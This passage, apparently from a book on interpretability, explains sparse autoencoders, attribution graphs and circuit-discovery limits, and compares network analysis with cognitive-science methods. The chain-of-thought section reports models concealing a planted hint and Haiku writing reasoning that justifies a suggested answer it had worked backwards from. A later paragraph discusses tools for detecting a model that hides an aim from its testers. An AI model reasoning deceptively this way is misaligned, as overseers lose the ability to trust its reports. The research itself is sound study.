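The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises many active entries in f. The columns of V need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the second penalty by shrinking f and enlarging V. Each entry of f is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it is active. A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to read, but a less accurate reconstruction. Llama Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the model Llama-3.1-8B, has about 131,000 features for the 4,096 activations at each layer.

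*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several ways sparse autoencoders fail. Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and training from different random starting weights can produce different features. The last failure is the identifiability problem again, because a good reconstruction can't establish which set of features the network uses.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network but not how the network computed them. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, also using features that are mostly inactive. Researchers can then follow the weights from one feature to the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

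### How an attribution graph is built

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. To explain Haiku's answer to one prompt, they proceed roughly as follows:

1. They run Haiku on the prompt and record its activations and attention patterns.
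2. They put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers and keep the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real layer, they add the difference back as an "error node".
4. They work backwards from the answer and calculate how much each feature, error node and input token contributed.
5. They delete the parts that contributed little and group features with related meanings by hand.

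The result is an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mostly features and the connections show how strongly one influences another. A feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation times the weight between them, and these contributions sum to the later feature's total input. Suppose "say Austin" receives a total input of 10, with 5 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital" and 2 from error nodes. Then a fifth of the input comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

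With the error nodes included, the substitute gives exactly the same answer as Haiku on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence for the graph, because the error nodes were calculated to produce it. They also have to be recalculated for each new prompt.

The graph also can't explain why information moved from one position to another in Haiku, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in a French prompt for the opposite of "small". An important interaction between "opposite" and "large" seemed to work by changing the attention patterns, so it did not appear in the graph.

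Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in Haiku itself. They fix their labels and groupings before they measure the results, so they can't relabel a feature to suit the outcome. Some of the agreement is still automatic, because their method holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, and the direct effects on features before that layer therefore have to match the graph. Effects on later features can differ from the graph, either because it missed something or because a chain of influence in the substitute model doesn't exist in Haiku. They give most weight to the effect on Haiku's answers, which doesn't depend on the transcoder's description of the activations.

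### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contained both a two-step route through Texas and a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step explanation by inhibiting groups of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku gave completions that weren't capitals. Haiku therefore seems to represent the state and the kind of answer separately,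 as the two-step explanation requires.

They then took "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention, although the researchers could choose how strongly to activate the new features. Some replacements that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

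Sacramento was also the answer to the Oakland prompt, so a mislabelled feature that meant "say Sacramento" would have produced the same result. A stricter test could take the features from a prompt about the largest city in Oakland's state, whose answer is Los Angeles. If Haiku still answered "Sacramento", it could not have copied the answer from that prompt. The swap also does not show how much the two-step route normally contributes compared with the shortcut, because the researchers strengthened one of the two.

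### Adding 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, going from "add something near 57" to "add something near 36 to something near 60" and then to "the sum is near 92". The other found the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activated "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The second imaginary network in the discussion of errors worked in essentially the same way.

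Lindsey and colleagues found the same last-digit feature active in texts with no visible addition. In a table of astronomical observations, a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Haiku predicted an end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped Haiku predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 should date from 1995 (1959 + 36). An explanation of "the addition circuit" has to cover such cases too, and nobody has yet explained how Haiku recognises that they call for addition.

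The researchers swapped features in this citation rather than in 36 + 59. They replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

However, column addition also predicts 1998, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A swap that removes the carry would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose we replaced the feature in 36 + 59 with one for numbers ending in 1 and 2. Column addition would give 3 in the units and 3 + 5 = 8 in the tens, so Haiku should answer 83. If the size of the answer instead comes from a separate estimate near 92, Haiku should answer 93.

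Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. When the researchers traced how Haiku produced 95 in this longer prompt, they found the same features as before. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process. The graph is good evidence that Haiku's description leaves out most of what happened, but weaker evidence that Haiku never carries, because a graph shows only a small part of the computation.

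### Most prompts remain unexplained

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They don't give separate figures for questions about capitals or for addition. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure isn't comparable with a measured failure rate such as the one in the axioms of Palumbo and colleagues. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic claims only that the method reveals parts of the pathway from input to output.

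The researchers do give a separate figure for one case study, in which they found planned rhyming words in about half of the poems they examined. In one poem, Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Replacing them with a feature for "green" changed the predicted last word, but only when the researchers made the change at the line break. In the poems where they found no planned words, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

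Researchers can draw only limited conclusions from a feature's absence from a graph, because the transcoder may have failed to capture it. When they do find a feature, they can change it and see whether the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and they acknowledge that their selection of cases is biased towards what their tools can detect.

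### Explanations written by models

Labelling millions of features by hand is impractical, so researchers increasingly use language models to write explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainer models to answer questions about a target model's activations. In the main experiments, the explainer was often a copy of the target, and they trained only the copy. To ask about a feature, they inserted its direction into the explainer's input in place of a word.

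For the main target, Llama-3.1-8B, another language model had written the feature labels used as correct answers. A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded how closely the explainer's description matched the label. The trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100. Reusing the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and an untrained copy scored 40.1 even when only the best of its five attempts was counted. In a second test, a simulator model used each description to predict where the feature would be active. Its predictions correlated at 0.45 with the real activations, slightly better than the 0.43 it reached with the original labels.

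Both tests check whether a description fits the texts that activate a feature, but not whether the target model uses the feature. They also depend on the models that do the grading. A human annotator who compared 100 pairs of descriptions agreed exactly with the grader on 64 and had the opposite preference on 3.

Li and colleagues then reviewed 100 explanations that had received a score of zero:

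| Main cause of the low score | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Poor or ambiguous original label | 43.5% |
| Error by the explainer | 27% |
| Feature active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| Error by the grader | 11% |

In one case, the original label described a feature as technical terms about computation, but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", and the explainer had correctly described it as marking contrasts. Li and colleagues conclude that automatic scores may underestimate the explainer. But they also count the rarely active features as failures of the explainer, which brings its share to 45 per cent. Reviewing only zero scores also can't reveal where the scores overestimate the explainer. If the original label is wrong and the explainer has learned to repeat it, the grader will give the false explanation the highest score.

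In two other tasks, the correct answers did not depend on a grader. In one of them, the target model, Qwen3-8B, completed facts such as "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers patched in activations from a similar prompt about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for a trained Llama model and 5.0 per cent for an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B.

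The trained copy's success is only limited evidence that it can interpret its own activations. When Li and colleagues trained it without the patched activation, it still scored 59.9 per cent, so most of its success must come from the prompt and the location of the patch. Only about four percentage points depend on the activation itself. This comparison serves the same purpose as a control task for a probe.

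In the other task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicted what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint. The trained copy was right 83.4 per cent of the time, against 58.1 per cent for the Llama model and 8.9 per cent for the untrained copy. The untrained copy predicted that the answer would change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the hint affected roughly half of the answers. Training improved the predictions, but this test changes the prompt rather than anything inside the network.

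Li and colleagues argue that models have privileged access to their own computations, because a model usually learned to explain its own features better than an unrelated model learned to explain them. But closely related models often did just as well. Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 at explaining the features of Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 on the original Gemma's features, while the original scored 43.5. Explainers generally did better when their activations resembled the target's. The advantage may therefore come from similar internal representations and need not involve self-knowledge.

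Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders don't need labels for their main training. One language model describes an activation in text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have preserved a lot of information, but it may still be false. Because the two models learn together, the second might learn to rebuild the right activation from a false statement. The descriptions often contain invented details. Anthropic considers the method well suited to suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in other ways.

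These checks provide different kinds of evidence:

| Explanation | What researchers compare it with | Changes activations in the target? | Relies on another model's judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Haiku's answers after they change features | Yes | No |
| Trained feature description | An automatic label, or real activations | No | Yes, a grader or simulator |
| Trained prediction of a patch | The target's answer after the patch | Yes | No |
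| Trained prediction about a hint | The target's answer without the hint | No, only the prompt | No |
| Text from a natural-language autoencoder | The original activation | No | Yes, a model that rebuilds the activation |

### Some circuits may be too hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard. A sufficient circuit is perfectly faithful, meaning that it gives the network's exact output by itself. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such a method.

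One of their proofs uses the puzzle of deciding, from a list of who knows whom, whether there is a group of k people who all know each other. The proof turns the list into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when such a group exists. For a group of four, the circuit has 6 neurons for the pairs, 4 for the people and the 2 extra neurons, or 12 in total. A fast way to find small circuits in every network would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is NP-hard.

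Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within whatever percentage of it the researcher chooses. The proofs also rule out several kinds of method that are only usually correct or usually fast.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to other questions about circuits:

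| What the researcher wants to find | Fast method for every network? |
|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size, for one input | No |
| The same, for every possible input | No, and probably harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | No |
| A small set of neurons to patch so that the output changes as intended | No |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | No |
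| Whether the output survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen set | No, unless the set is small |
| A sufficient circuit for one input, with at least one neuron known to be indispensable | Yes |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs but not to another | Yes |

("No" again assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.) Using a shallow network doesn't generally help.

Checking a circuit is a different problem from finding one. To check a circuit proposed for one input, we only have to run it on that input and compare its output with the network's. Checking it on every possible input is much harder, and Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset can fail on other inputs. For the question about losing neurons, which resembles the completeness criterion for circuits, even checking a claim can be infeasible.

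The second-to-last row of the table is feasible because it only requires finding one point where removing a neuron breaks the circuit. Suppose we remove neurons one at a time in any fixed order. The circuit works at the start and doesn't work once every neuron is gone, so some removal must break it. We can find one by testing the circuit with half the neurons removed, then repeatedly halving the range that still contains a change from working to broken. With 1,000 neurons, this takes about 10 tests. The circuit just before that removal contains one neuron it can't work without, but it may also contain hundreds of irrelevant ones.

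Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods succeed mainly at finding circuits of this kind. One such method removes a component whenever doing so has little effect on the output. That would explain why it often finds something useful but also leaves in unnecessary parts.

These worst-case results show that no fast method works on every network, including networks designed to encode a difficult puzzle. A trained language model might have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Engineers also solve many large NP-hard problems in practice, and some questions about single inputs can be translated into a form that existing software handles fairly well. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have such a structure, but say the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is indirect, since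 a method can also fail because it is badly designed.

The proofs concern individual neurons in simple feed-forward networks. Transformers contain layers of this type, so the results are relevant to neuron-by-neuron searches of language models. They are less relevant to searches for a rough circuit made of larger components.

### Partial explanations and opaque tools

A partial explanation can be useful without describing the whole network. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers inhibited these features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile system that it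 had also represented. A doctor who knew that the first suggestion depended on preeclampsia could check that diagnosis without understanding the rest of the computation. (Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for real medical decisions.)

Critics can reply that the tools have become as hard to check as the models. A transcoder with 30 million features is a large network, and a natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. When such a tool produces a strange result, the fault may lie with the target, the tool, the labels or the grader. The review of 100 zero scores shows how often the fault can lie outside the explainer.

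Researchers can test a tool's output without understanding how the tool produced it, so complexity alone isn't a good reason to reject a tool. If a natural-language autoencoder describes Haiku as thinking of Texas, they can patch in the representation of California and see whether the answer changes to Sacramento. Li and colleagues want researchers to confirm a model's descriptions of itself with more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high. Simple tools need such tests too, because some probes turned out to read values that the network didn't use.

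This defence works better for what a tool finds than for what it misses. Suppose an engineer uses a tool to check whether a model is hiding an aim from its testers. If the tool reports one, she can intervene on the features involved and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it reports nothing, she has no feature to change, and the model may have no hidden aim or one that the tool can't represent. To judge how much reassurance that result offers, she would need to know how often the tool detects hidden aims in models that have them, but researchers have few such models except those they have trained to have one.

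## Which standards from the study of minds and brains carry over to neural networks?

Psychologists test theories of the mind with reaction times, errors and verbal reports. Neuroscientists test theories of the brain by recording from it and by silencing or damaging parts of it. These methods rest on assumptions about people and animals that may not hold for neural networks. Some of them are doubtful even for people, according to Buller.

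Even a network that struggles exactly where people struggle may run a different algorithm from theirs.

### Reaction time

Reaction times are evidence about mental steps only if the steps take predictable amounts of time. In Buller's example, problem A takes 10 steps and problem B takes 7 under one theory, while a rival theory reverses these numbers. People are slower on A, which seems to favour the first theory. But Buller cites neuron firing times of 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of neuron. If the rival's 10 steps for B run on the fastest neurons, they take 2 milliseconds, and if its 7 steps for A run on the slowest, they take 3.5, so the rival also predicts slower responses on A. To rule this out, researchers have to specify which type of brain state carries out each type of step in each theory before anyone measures the times.

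Researchers can count the tokens in a reasoning model's chain of thought as a counterpart to human response time. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compared the two measures in four domains of reasoning. The length of a model's chain of thought predicted how long people took, both across problems within a task and across tasks.

Part of such a correlation could come from reading, since a long problem takes people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.669 between problem length and people's response times. The researchers removed from both measures the part that problem length predicted, then correlated the remainders. If problems of a certain length usually take 40 seconds and one takes 50, only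 the extra 10 seconds count (the researchers did this with logarithms). The correlation remained, for example in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and leaving out wrong answers made no significant difference.

People and reasoning models seem to find many of the same problems demanding. But as *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content moderation dilemmas* (2025) acknowledges, this correlation doesn't establish any connection between their algorithms. Critics published objections to de Varda's study, and de Varda's group replied that the alignment is an empirical phenomenon worth explaining, which is a fair but modest defence. The alignment may also have limits, because people can give up on a problem while a model keeps writing, as the title of *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests.

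Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, use the term "linking hypothesis" for the assumption that connects a model's output to a human measurement. Here the assumption is that more tokens correspond to more mental effort. They warn that a difference in length may not reflect a difference in the mechanism under study, and that an instruction about answer format can also change the length. Buller's problem also applies, because a model may use 3 tokens for one step and 30 for another.

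Well-chosen problems are more informative about which method someone uses than a large and varied collection. Someone who counts up by ones needs about three times as many steps for 61 + 38 as for 61 + 12, while someone who adds in columns needs the same number for both. In a collection where the larger numbers also have more digits, problems with larger numbers would tend to take more steps under either method.

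Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, used such contrasts differently, comparing people's reaction times with the accuracy of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one task, five of six pictures followed a geometric rule and the sixth broke it. Across 37 rules, the models were less accurate where people were slower (correlation −0.73). Budny and colleagues think people handle complex pictures by looking at one part after another, and that the models can't do this because they can only work step by step in text.

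Human and model accuracy were also correlated (0.75), so some rules may simply be harder for any system. A counting task gives better evidence. When shapes overlapped, the models counted them more accurately if each had its own colour. Budny and colleagues had predicted this, because a model can list "the red one" and "the blue one" in text but can't easily list five identical shapes. General difficulty doesn't explain such a specific benefit. However, the models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

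The most disputed comparison with human response times involves the language model Centaur. Marcel Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B further on more than ten million decisions that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They estimated response times with Hick's law, under which people take longer to choose when the choice is more uncertain, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of Centaur's probabilities. For two options, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 90 to 10 has 0.47 bits. Centaur's entropies accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in human response times, compared with 75 per cent for the original Llama and 77 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks.

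Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this result follows from how Centaur was trained. Training pushed Centaur to give each option the probability with which people choose it. If people split evenly on a question, Centaur learns to split evenly too, so the entropy of its predictions is high where Hick's law predicts that people are slow. The entropy adds no information beyond the predicted choices. Centaur uses as much computation on an even choice as on an easy one.

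This objection seems right about processing, but it overstates the case in one respect, because a perfect match to people's choices would predict their response times perfectly only if Hick's law were exact. Most of the fit didn't need Centaur's special training, since the original Llama reached 75 per cent without it. The statistic used, a "conditional" R², normally includes differences between groups that the analysis fits separately, which may be partly why all three figures are so high. None of the three figures measures how many steps Centaur takes. To find that out, researchers need to measure the amount of processing inside the network, for example by finding the layer at which an answer becomes readable, on problems where rival algorithms predict different amounts.

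### Thinking aloud and chains of thought

When Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud, they assumed that people can report at least some of the mental states they pass through. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged this assumption. Their participants often failed to mention things that had demonstrably influenced them. Other people, who had only read a description of the experiment, gave the same explanations when they guessed at the participants' mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants were also guessing, based on general ideas about what influences people.

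Anders Ericsson and Simon replied that reports are more reliable when people give them during a task that needs conscious attention, because the relevant thoughts are then still in short-term memory. Buller accepts that this may be true but doesn't think it helps enough. A person solving a logic problem may truthfully say that she noticed a rule applied to lines 1 and 3. But noticing this results from many smaller steps that she can't report, and several different procedures could have produced it.

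A model's chain of thought can be part of its computation, because each token it writes becomes input to its later forward passes. A transcript of a person thinking aloud looks similar, but the person could usually have had the same thoughts in silence. The model also does a lot of computation within each forward pass, which the text may not describe.

One way to test the text is to plant an influence and see whether the model reports it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and selected the cases in which the hint had changed a model's answer to the suggested one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The experiment closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's, and its result is similar.

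Researchers can also look for the influence in the activations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that somebody had already got 4. The correct answer is 3. Haiku's written steps went from a cosine of about 0.8 to the answer 4, but the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get the cosine.

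Editing a model's written reasoning tests whether the model uses it. Suppose a model writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1" on its way to 47 + 38 = 85. A researcher changes "carry 1" to "carry 0" and lets the model continue. If it now answers 75, it took the carry from the text. If it still answers 85, it may not have used the text, or it may have detected the error and corrected it. Even a model that uses the written carry may also use information it didn't write down.

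These tests support different conclusions that are easily confused. The hint experiments show that a chain of thought can leave out a decisive influence, but not that the rest of the text had no effect on the answer. Shah and colleagues list other ways the text can mislead, such as by justifying an answer the model had already reached. In some cases, researchers could read information about the answer from the model's hidden states before it had written any reasoning.

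The depth limit on a forward pass gives some guidance about when to trust a chain of thought. A model can add 47 and 38 in one pass, so what it writes about the sum may play no part in computing it. If a problem needs far more sequential steps than the model has layers, and no shortcut exists, a correct answer has to depend on the tokens in between. Readers could still misunderstand how those tokens encode the intermediate results. Researchers explaining a network can therefore use a chain of thought as a source of hypotheses about intermediate states, but they have to confirm those hypotheses by patching or editing.

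Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of people's explanations with those of outside observers is also worth copying. If a second model sees only the prompt and writes the same explanation as the first, the first model may have written its explanation without any access to its own computation. Li and colleagues included a control of this type in their experiments on models that explain activations, and the explainer kept most of its success without the activation it was supposed to explain.

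### Errors

Two systems that are both 90 per cent accurate will agree on most problems even if they have nothing else in common. To correct for this, Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure called error consistency in 2020. If the two systems have accuracies p and q and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share of problems equal to

e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

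If they actually do so on a share o, their error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

For two systems with 90 per cent accuracy, e is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. With 100 problems, each fails on 10, and the result depends on how many of the failures they share:

| Problems that both get wrong | Agreement (o) | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
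| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks of that period made errors on the same images as one another far more often than chance predicts, but on the same images as people only slightly more often than chance.

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a system gives. If one child forgets to carry and writes 75 for 47 + 38, and another miscounts and writes 84, the measure counts them as agreeing. High error consistency therefore can't show that two systems use the same algorithm, although low consistency suggests that they may not.

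Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, also looked at the kinds of mistakes models make. They gave 54 open-weight language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In the 2-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which appeared recently but not two places earlier. Both people and the models wrongly say "match" more often to lures than to other non-matching letters. A researcher who checked only for this effect would have counted it as a similarity.

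The Stroop task produced the same sort of result. The participant has to name a colour and ignore a written word, which may name a different colour. Conflict between the two causes more errors in both people and models, but the details differ a lot:

| | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: "match" to an ordinary non-matching letter | 7.1 | 32.8 |
| 2-back: "match" to true matches, minus "match" to lures | 36.7 | 4.8 |
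| Stroop: correct when word and colour agree | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| Stroop: correct when they conflict | 92.5 | 55.5 |
| Stroop: answers with the word when they conflict | 4.2 | 37.6 |

The models hardly distinguished true matches from lures, which suggests that many of them respond to whether a letter appeared recently and largely ignore its position. That is only a guess, since the study didn't look inside the models. Larger models did not consistently resemble people more closely. The excess of false matches in the 2-back task remained after Hou and colleagues excluded the 16 models that gave nearly the same answer every time.

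However, the tasks weren't really the same for people and models. People had to remember the earlier letters under time pressure, while the models could look back at them. In another task, people heard a list of words five times and recalled about 1.5 more words with each round. The models recalled slightly fewer, but the list stayed in view, so they had nothing to learn. A task that tests memory in people can test copying or following instructions in a model, and the model's errors then need a different interpretation.

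Buller's more general objection to error evidence is that if two theories of arithmetic both reproduce everything people do, including their mistakes, the mistakes can't help us choose between them. This is true, but rival explanations are seldom so complete. Most begin as accounts of how a system gets the right answer and disagree about what happens when it fails, as the dropped-carry and noisy-estimate accounts of addition do, so errors can still distinguish them. If two explanations predict the same answers even when the network fails, researchers have to change something inside the network to tell them apart.

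An explanation of a neural network should predict the network's own mistakes, whether or not people make the same ones, so human errors are the wrong reference for testing it.

### Shared basic operations

Strong equivalence requires shared basic operations, so researchers who study people first have to find out which operations are basic. Pylyshyn proposed a test called cognitive penetrability. A process is cognitively penetrable if changing what a person believes or wants changes the process in a way that makes sense given the new belief or goal. A penetrable process depends on knowledge and reasoning, so it can't be one of the fixed operations from which reasoning is built.

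The test grew out of a dispute about mental images. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had asked people to memorise a map and then imagine moving their attention across it. People took longer to reach more distant places, as if the mind had a built-in picture to scan. When Pylyshyn instead asked people to imagine, for example, one light going off and another coming on, distance no longer affected the time. He concluded that people in the original experiments had been using their knowledge of what it is like to look across a real map. By contrast, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so that illusion is a better candidate for a product of fixed machinery.

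A network's basic operations don't need Pylyshyn's test, because engineers chose them. But a version of the test can show whether a model's method is fixed or depends on the prompt. When Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Pro which method of addition to use, its errors went from erratic to regular. So whatever it normally does with long sums isn't built in. The comparison with people is loose, because Pylyshyn's test counts only changes that make sense given the content, and a prompt can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to its meaning, such as its punctuation.

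Centaur seems to fail in the opposite direction. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still predicted people's usual choices. People would act differently if the instructions changed. Centaur's success on the original tasks therefore can't depend entirely on what the instructions mean.

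Da Pelo and colleagues compared Centaur with theories of human learning on a gambling task. The player first chooses between two rockets, each of which flies to its own planet with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise to the other one. On the planet, the player makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. People mix two strategies, which differ, for example, when a rocket lands on its less likely planet and the player wins. The simpler strategy is to choose the same rocket again because it led to a reward. The other is to use the structure of the task and switch to the other rocket, which reaches that planet more often.

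From theories of how people do this, Da Pelo and colleagues derived four requirements:

| Requirement | Weight | Does Centaur meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| It updates its estimates after each reward | 1/3 | No, its weights are fixed during the task |
| It combines the probability of reaching each planet with that planet's value | 1/3 | No, it has no explicit mechanism for this |
| It keeps information from the first choice until the reward | 1/6 | Yes, the history stays in its input |
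| Its memory holds only three or four items | 1/6 | No |

Centaur's structural score is thus 1/6, although its mixture of strategies resembled people's closely enough to earn full marks for errors.

The last row describes a clear difference in architecture, but the first two are less certain. A transformer with fixed weights could keep a running estimate of each planet's value in its activations and update it as the history grows. It could also multiply probabilities by values within a forward pass without a separate part labelled for the purpose. Da Pelo and colleagues inferred the "no" in the first two rows from how Centaur works in general. Researchers would have to probe and patch its activations to find out what it does on this task.

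A brain and a transformer can't be strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense, even if they solve a problem by the same steps at some higher level, because their basic operations are too different. A transformer runs through a fixed series of layers, can look up any earlier token directly, and doesn't change its weights as it answers. Brains work with living cells whose connections change with experience, and human working memory loses items within seconds unless people keep them active.

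Richardson and colleagues consider that standard neither attainable nor desirable for AI. They propose a grade between weak equivalence and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, but they call the new grade "strong" and rename Pylyshyn's:

| What two systems share | Pylyshyn's term | Richardson and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | weak equivalence | weak equivalence |
| Seven features of the process | none | strong equivalence |
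| Algorithm and basic operations | strong equivalence | hard equivalence |

The seven features are repeated trial and revision, returning to a problem over time, tolerating uncertainty, responding to the material, judging which problems are worthwhile, being accountable to other people, and being changed by the work. Each system may have them in its own way. Richardson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a feature from displaying it. For example, when copies of similar models debate a question, each round on average leaves their beliefs unchanged, so the debate adds little to a majority vote. Richardson and colleagues conclude that such a debate displays accountability to others but doesn't carry it out.

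The new grade may be useful for comparing how people and AI systems work on a long project, but it is too coarse for explaining a network. Two children could match on all seven features while using different algorithms, one adding by columns and the other by counting. It is impossible to match a brain to a transformer, but this doesn't affect whether an algorithm matches the transformer. To test that match, researchers can choose a level of detail, such as digits and carries, and require the network's states to correspond to the algorithm's at that level. Researchers can already do this with causal abstraction and the axioms of Palumbo and colleagues.

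### Lesions and recordings

Losing an ability after damage to part of the brain does not prove that the ability depends on that part. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches in their paper on the logic of inference. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song immediately. Permanently destroying the same region also disrupts the song, but the bird later recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that normally receive signals from the region, so its effect was larger than the region's own contribution.

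Networks can produce the opposite mistake. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that when they removed an attention head from a language model, later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and later heads add 2 more than before when it is removed. The logit then falls by only 1, so the head looks less important than it is.

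The finch takes time to recover, and its brain may change in the meantime, whereas the network compensates within a single forward pass, with its weights unchanged. A researcher can also prevent the compensation by keeping the later heads at the values they had before the removal, in which case the logit falls by the full 3. The drop of 3 measures what the head contributes directly, and the drop of 1 measures how much the model's answer depends on having it. A biologist can't usually fix the activity of the rest of a brain in this way. To imitate the finch's recovery, the researcher could remove the head and train the network further to find out whether it can learn to do without the head.

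Combining lesions can reveal how parts work together. Before a mouse makes a movement it has prepared, activity in a region on both sides of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. This suggests that each side can keep the plan by itself and restore it to the other. Silencing only one side might have led a researcher to conclude that the region didn't matter. Tests of a circuit's completeness disable sets of components together for the same reason.

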